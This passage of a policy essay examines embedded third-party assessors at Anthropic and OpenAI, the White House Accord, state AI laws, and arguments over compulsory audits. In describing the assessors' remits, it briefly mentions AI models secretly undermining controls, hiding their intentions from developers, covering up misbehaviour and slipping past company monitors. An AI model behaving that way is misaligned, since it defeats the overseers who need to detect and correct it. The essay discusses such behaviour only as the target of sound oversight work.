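Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fairly describes what METR can see. But Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

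#### Checking the company's own assessment

Anthropic writes Risk Reports, in which it explains how likely it thinks its models are to cause a catastrophe, and why, and describes its safeguards. These reports are narrower than impact assessments but similar in kind, so an outside review of one is close to an audit of an impact assessment.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

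METR then reviewed two chapters of the August report. The first was about misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much damage, rather than because of the safeguards. It also doubted that Anthropic's method would have reliably detected a high risk.

The reviewers had read an unpublished version of the report that included examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. According to 春夏冬, this convinced them that two of the dangers were greater, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. They asked Anthropic to publish four of the items it had withheld. Someone who audits only the published version of an assessment may therefore be too optimistic.

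The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An auditor should look for this kind of error, where a company may have misjudged whether its product has crossed a limit the company set. But METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July.

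Another evaluator, the biosecurity research group SecureBio, reviewed what Anthropic had written in February about chemical and biological weapons. It received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, then asked more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. It agreed with Anthropic's ratings, which ranged from very low to low. A certification audit leaves far less time for each assessment than SecureBio had.

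Anthropic could have vetoed SecureBio's review and METR's October review, because both began under older terms. It redacted nothing from METR's review, and METR reported that its conclusions had not changed.

#### The missing evidence

Anthropic did use its power to redact in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's staff had spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

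Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, although the terms it described in October limited redactions to agreed categories. This is possibly because METR had started work in August, before Anthropic announced the October terms.

A British parliamentary committee asked for the full version and the reasons for the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full version because the information could help other AI developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

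The MPs therefore have to trust METR. That is better than trusting Anthropic alone, and METR was at least free to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But if even a parliament can't see the evidence, no outsider can tell whether the assessors made a mistake.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company. All four deal with the alignment and monitoring of its models, but their jobs differ:

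- **Apollo Research**, which tests AI for deceptive behaviour, will investigate whether models secretly try to undermine the controls on them.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will check whether OpenAI's own tests are good at detecting problems such as deception and manipulation.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed.
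- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI find and fix problems during training.

Transluce's role is the most relevant to impact assessments because it involves checking the quality of a company's own evidence. The table compares the terms of that role, as given in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, with Apollo's terms and with METR's at Anthropic.

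| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, with a few exceptions | Selected models, training records and employees | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
| Publication | Its own analysis, without Anthropic's approval | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |
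| Redaction | Agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce warns that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

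Conversations are useful to an auditor because people mention things that nobody wrote down. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can ask for more. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

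If an auditor worked under the same rule at the hiring tool's developer, and an engineer told her that nobody had run the age test, she could look for the test records, find none and report that. But if the engineer told her that a manager had ignored his objections in a meeting, she might have no other evidence, and the company could keep his account out of her report.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement. Transluce has gone further and will publish a record of the access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Every audit should include such a record, which takes almost no extra work and would have helped readers of the redacted report on Meta's privacy programme.

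OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but it makes less sense for a false claim in an impact assessment, since customers may be relying on the claim in the meantime.

Goodfire's work is hardly an audit. Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned down the offer, which counts in favour of its independence, but an organisation that helps to fix a training run can't then audit it.

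### Who pays the assessors

METR took no money from Anthropic for its November assessment, although it used Anthropic's models for free. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI either, only computing power, equipment and desks. METR can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but few other auditors could. The developer of a hiring tool is unlikely to find a nonprofit willing to check its impact assessment for free.

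Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. It thinks the money should eventually come from governments or from a fund with several contributors. Neither kind of funding exists yet, so Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but an investment of that size gives it a reason to keep Anthropic satisfied.

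Friendships can also make an assessor less independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with people from AI labs. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

This is a serious objection, and METR still has these ties even though it is open about them. But its reviews don't seem lenient. It said publicly that one of Anthropic's risk assessments failed to support its conclusion, which is more than most paid auditors have said about a client. Social ties might more subtly affect which questions assessors choose, because people who share the industry's worries about catastrophe may overlook more ordinary harms.

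### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists its four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Congress could later turn them into law.

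On 3 December the White House announced deadlines, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who would presumably apply them.

The Accord's wording is loose enough that a company could probably comply without showing anyone an impact assessment. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", so an organisation that only tests models would seem to count. OpenAI presents its four assessors as a way of meeting the commitment.

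Avani Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, makes a similar criticism. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the Accord requires companies to get independent assessments but doesn't define who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

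Schellman sells AI audits, including the ISO/IEC 42001 certification described earlier, so it would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Desai is still right about the gap, because Goodfire and METR are both among OpenAI's four assessors even though Goodfire mainly advises the company's researchers and METR sets its own priorities within an agreed scope.

Desai proposes remedies including minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the auditors' work. Most of these would help regardless of who does the audit. But strict accreditation rules could backfire if they excluded specialists such as METR and let in firms that know much about internal controls but little about AI. Desai acknowledges that both kinds of expertise are necessary. She also warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers.

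### State laws

Illinois has gone further than the Accord by passing a law on audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. A legal duty is harder for developers to drop than a voluntary promise.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly independent audits of developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A weaker law, SB 53, followed in 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to commission an audit.

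SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A hiring tool that rejected every older applicant in California would fall far below these thresholds. All of these frontier laws would probably exclude its developer anyway, because that company doesn't build the most capable models.

*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. Some would require audits of particular uses of AI, and some would have private organisations certify whole models. Others would create one central testing body or have a government agency approve systems before release. People who agree that AI needs "independent audits" may therefore want different things, and only some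 of these plans would involve reading an impact assessment.

### Catastrophes and everyday harms

The titles of the reports on METR's website show that it looks for sabotage, automated research, AI that covers up misbehaviour, and weaknesses in companies' monitoring. None of the titles mentions discrimination, lost jobs or privacy. According to OpenAI, the outside testing of its earlier model GPT-5 covered a similar range, including deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work.

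| Harm | Would the embedded assessors look for it? |
|---|---|
| A model hides its intentions from its developers | Yes, at both companies |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Yes, SecureBio reviews this at Anthropic |
| A model manipulates people | Partly, since Transluce will check OpenAI's tests for it |
| An employer uses a model to rank applicants, and it marks down older people | Not in the published plans |
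| A model replaces a town's call centre workers | Not in the published plans |
| A benefits agency's chatbot gives worse answers in Samoan | Not in the published plans |

It makes sense to start with severe risks because a catastrophe could hurt everyone, including people who never use AI, and the developer is often the only organisation with the evidence. By contrast, employers and regulators can study a hiring tool's rankings without inside access to OpenAI.

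But the everyday harms are already happening, and a general-purpose model can affect millions of decisions at once. If the hiring tool used a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, the tool's developer might truthfully tell customers that independent experts had assessed the model, even if none of them had tested it on a CV. Transluce also studies other subjects, such as child safety, so the narrow scope reflects what these companies and assessors agreed on, not a lack of people who care about other harms.

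The assessors' method at Anthropic could work for other subjects too. METR read a company's assessment, asked for the evidence behind it, compared the public and private versions, and reported where the argument failed. An employment specialist could do the same with the hiring tool's impact assessment, and would need less secrecy and computing power.

### Should independent audits be compulsory?

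BSA, a trade group for software companies such as Microsoft, opposes compulsory outside audits. It argues that internal assessments work and that there aren't enough agreed standards or qualified auditors. Supporters of compulsory audits reply that a company reviewing itself has a conflict of interest, and that standards will develop once the law creates demand for them.

#### Do internal assessments work?

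They sometimes do. Microsoft's safeguard against Phi-4 inferring personal traits, for example, worked well in the company's own tests.

However, the cases in which outsiders have read the assessments give little support to the broader claim. The British regulator found fault with Snap's assessment, and METR found fault with Anthropic's February report. These cases had attracted attention, so they don't show how often assessments are faulty, and companies publish too few assessments for BSA to show that either. A company confident in its assessments could settle the matter by letting someone check a random sample.

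#### Are standards and auditors lacking?

For catastrophic risks, the opponents are largely right. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes much the same point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She writes that there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make structured claims that outsiders can cleanly verify. She worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it.

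The argument is much weaker for an ordinary impact assessment. An auditor doesn't need a new science to check whether a company ran the test it described, and Canada already has a guide for experts who review such documents. Some questions, such as how large an age gap is acceptable, will still require judgment.

Auditors are scarce too, at least for frontier AI. METR is supplying assessors to two of the largest developers at once, and the other signatories of the Accord also need someone by the end of December. If every AI company needed such specialists next year, many would end up with people who could only work through a checklist. That is a good reason to phase in a requirement, starting with the riskiest products, but not to rule one out, because few people will train for the job if no company has to pay for it.

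#### Do outside audits remove the conflict of interest?

The Center for Democracy and Technology says outside assessments could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more perspectives. But paid auditors have a conflict too, as X illustrated when it replaced a critical auditor. A law that only requires companies to buy an audit moves part of the conflict from their staff to the auditor they hire. Supporters of compulsory audits need to explain who will choose the auditor, as well as why an audit is needed.

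#### Will standards follow?

The evidence is mixed. New York's bias auditors have a common standard, but city officials prescribed it, so it did not develop from the auditors' experience. The Digital Services Act has created demand for audits but has not yet produced a good method for judging the quality of a risk assessment.

Standards can also begin to develop without a legal duty. Transluce will describe its working conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Desai points to a new service from AICPA and AIUC that combines a traditional review of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Both are useful, but AEF-1 covers evaluators' working conditions and doesn't define when a risk is too high.

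Cotra's article suggests a need for openness that both sides tend to overlook. Its subtitle warns against relying on "opaque judgment" in developing safety standards. Auditors can't learn from one another's methods and mistakes if companies redact the evidence, so a compulsory audit would add little to the profession's knowledge if it were never published.

On balance, the case for compulsory audits is strong where people already know how to check the claims, which is true of most of an ordinary impact assessment. For catastrophic risks, it would be safer to require access and publication first, and to require pass-or-fail verdicts only once the methods improve. BSA's objections mainly apply to those verdicts.

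### What a sound audit needs

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It suggests that New York's hiring law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, access and the freedom to publish. This is a good list, but an audit also needs criteria for the auditor to apply and consequences for a company that fails.

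METR was able to question whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold because the company had set one in advance. Having a regulator set the threshold would be better still, because a company can make its own criteria easy to meet. Common criteria also let buyers compare products. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

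**Access.** The auditor should see the unredacted assessment, the tests behind it and the people who wrote it. How much more access she needs depends on what she is asked to conclude. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, they monitor the company continuously and can be confident in their findings even if it tries to deceive them. Labels like these would stop a company from presenting a week-long audit as a year-long one. The paper is about developers' safety and security claims, but the levels would suit an audit of an impact assessment equally well.

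**Competence.** The team needs expertise in both the technology and the people it affects. Solaiman also warns that an evaluator who tests only a model can miss the effects of the software around it. The hiring tool's model might rank applicants 29, 30 and 31 almost equally, while the screen shows recruiters only the first 30. An auditor who never looked at the screen would miss that cutoff, which is the most important thing about the product.

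A company could pay for an audit without choosing the auditor, which would help keep the auditor independent. The US government, for example, had to approve Meta's privacy assessor. A regulator could also assign auditors, who would be paid from a common fund. Auditors should have fixed terms so that the company can't dismiss them for unwelcome findings. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

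The public version of an audit report may need redactions to protect a company's real secrets, but someone other than the company and the auditor should be able to read the full version. At OpenAI, Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator would be more independent of the company than a board committee.

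METR can publish a warning, but it can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model. Under the Accord, a company's internal teams deal with the risks that assessors identify, and an independent board committee oversees the response. Keeping the decision inside the company may be reasonable when the science is uncertain, but it is harder to defend when the auditor has found a plain falsehood. If the hiring tool's developer claimed to have run an age test and hadn't, a law could bar it from selling the tool until it had run the test and require it to tell every employer that had already bought the tool.
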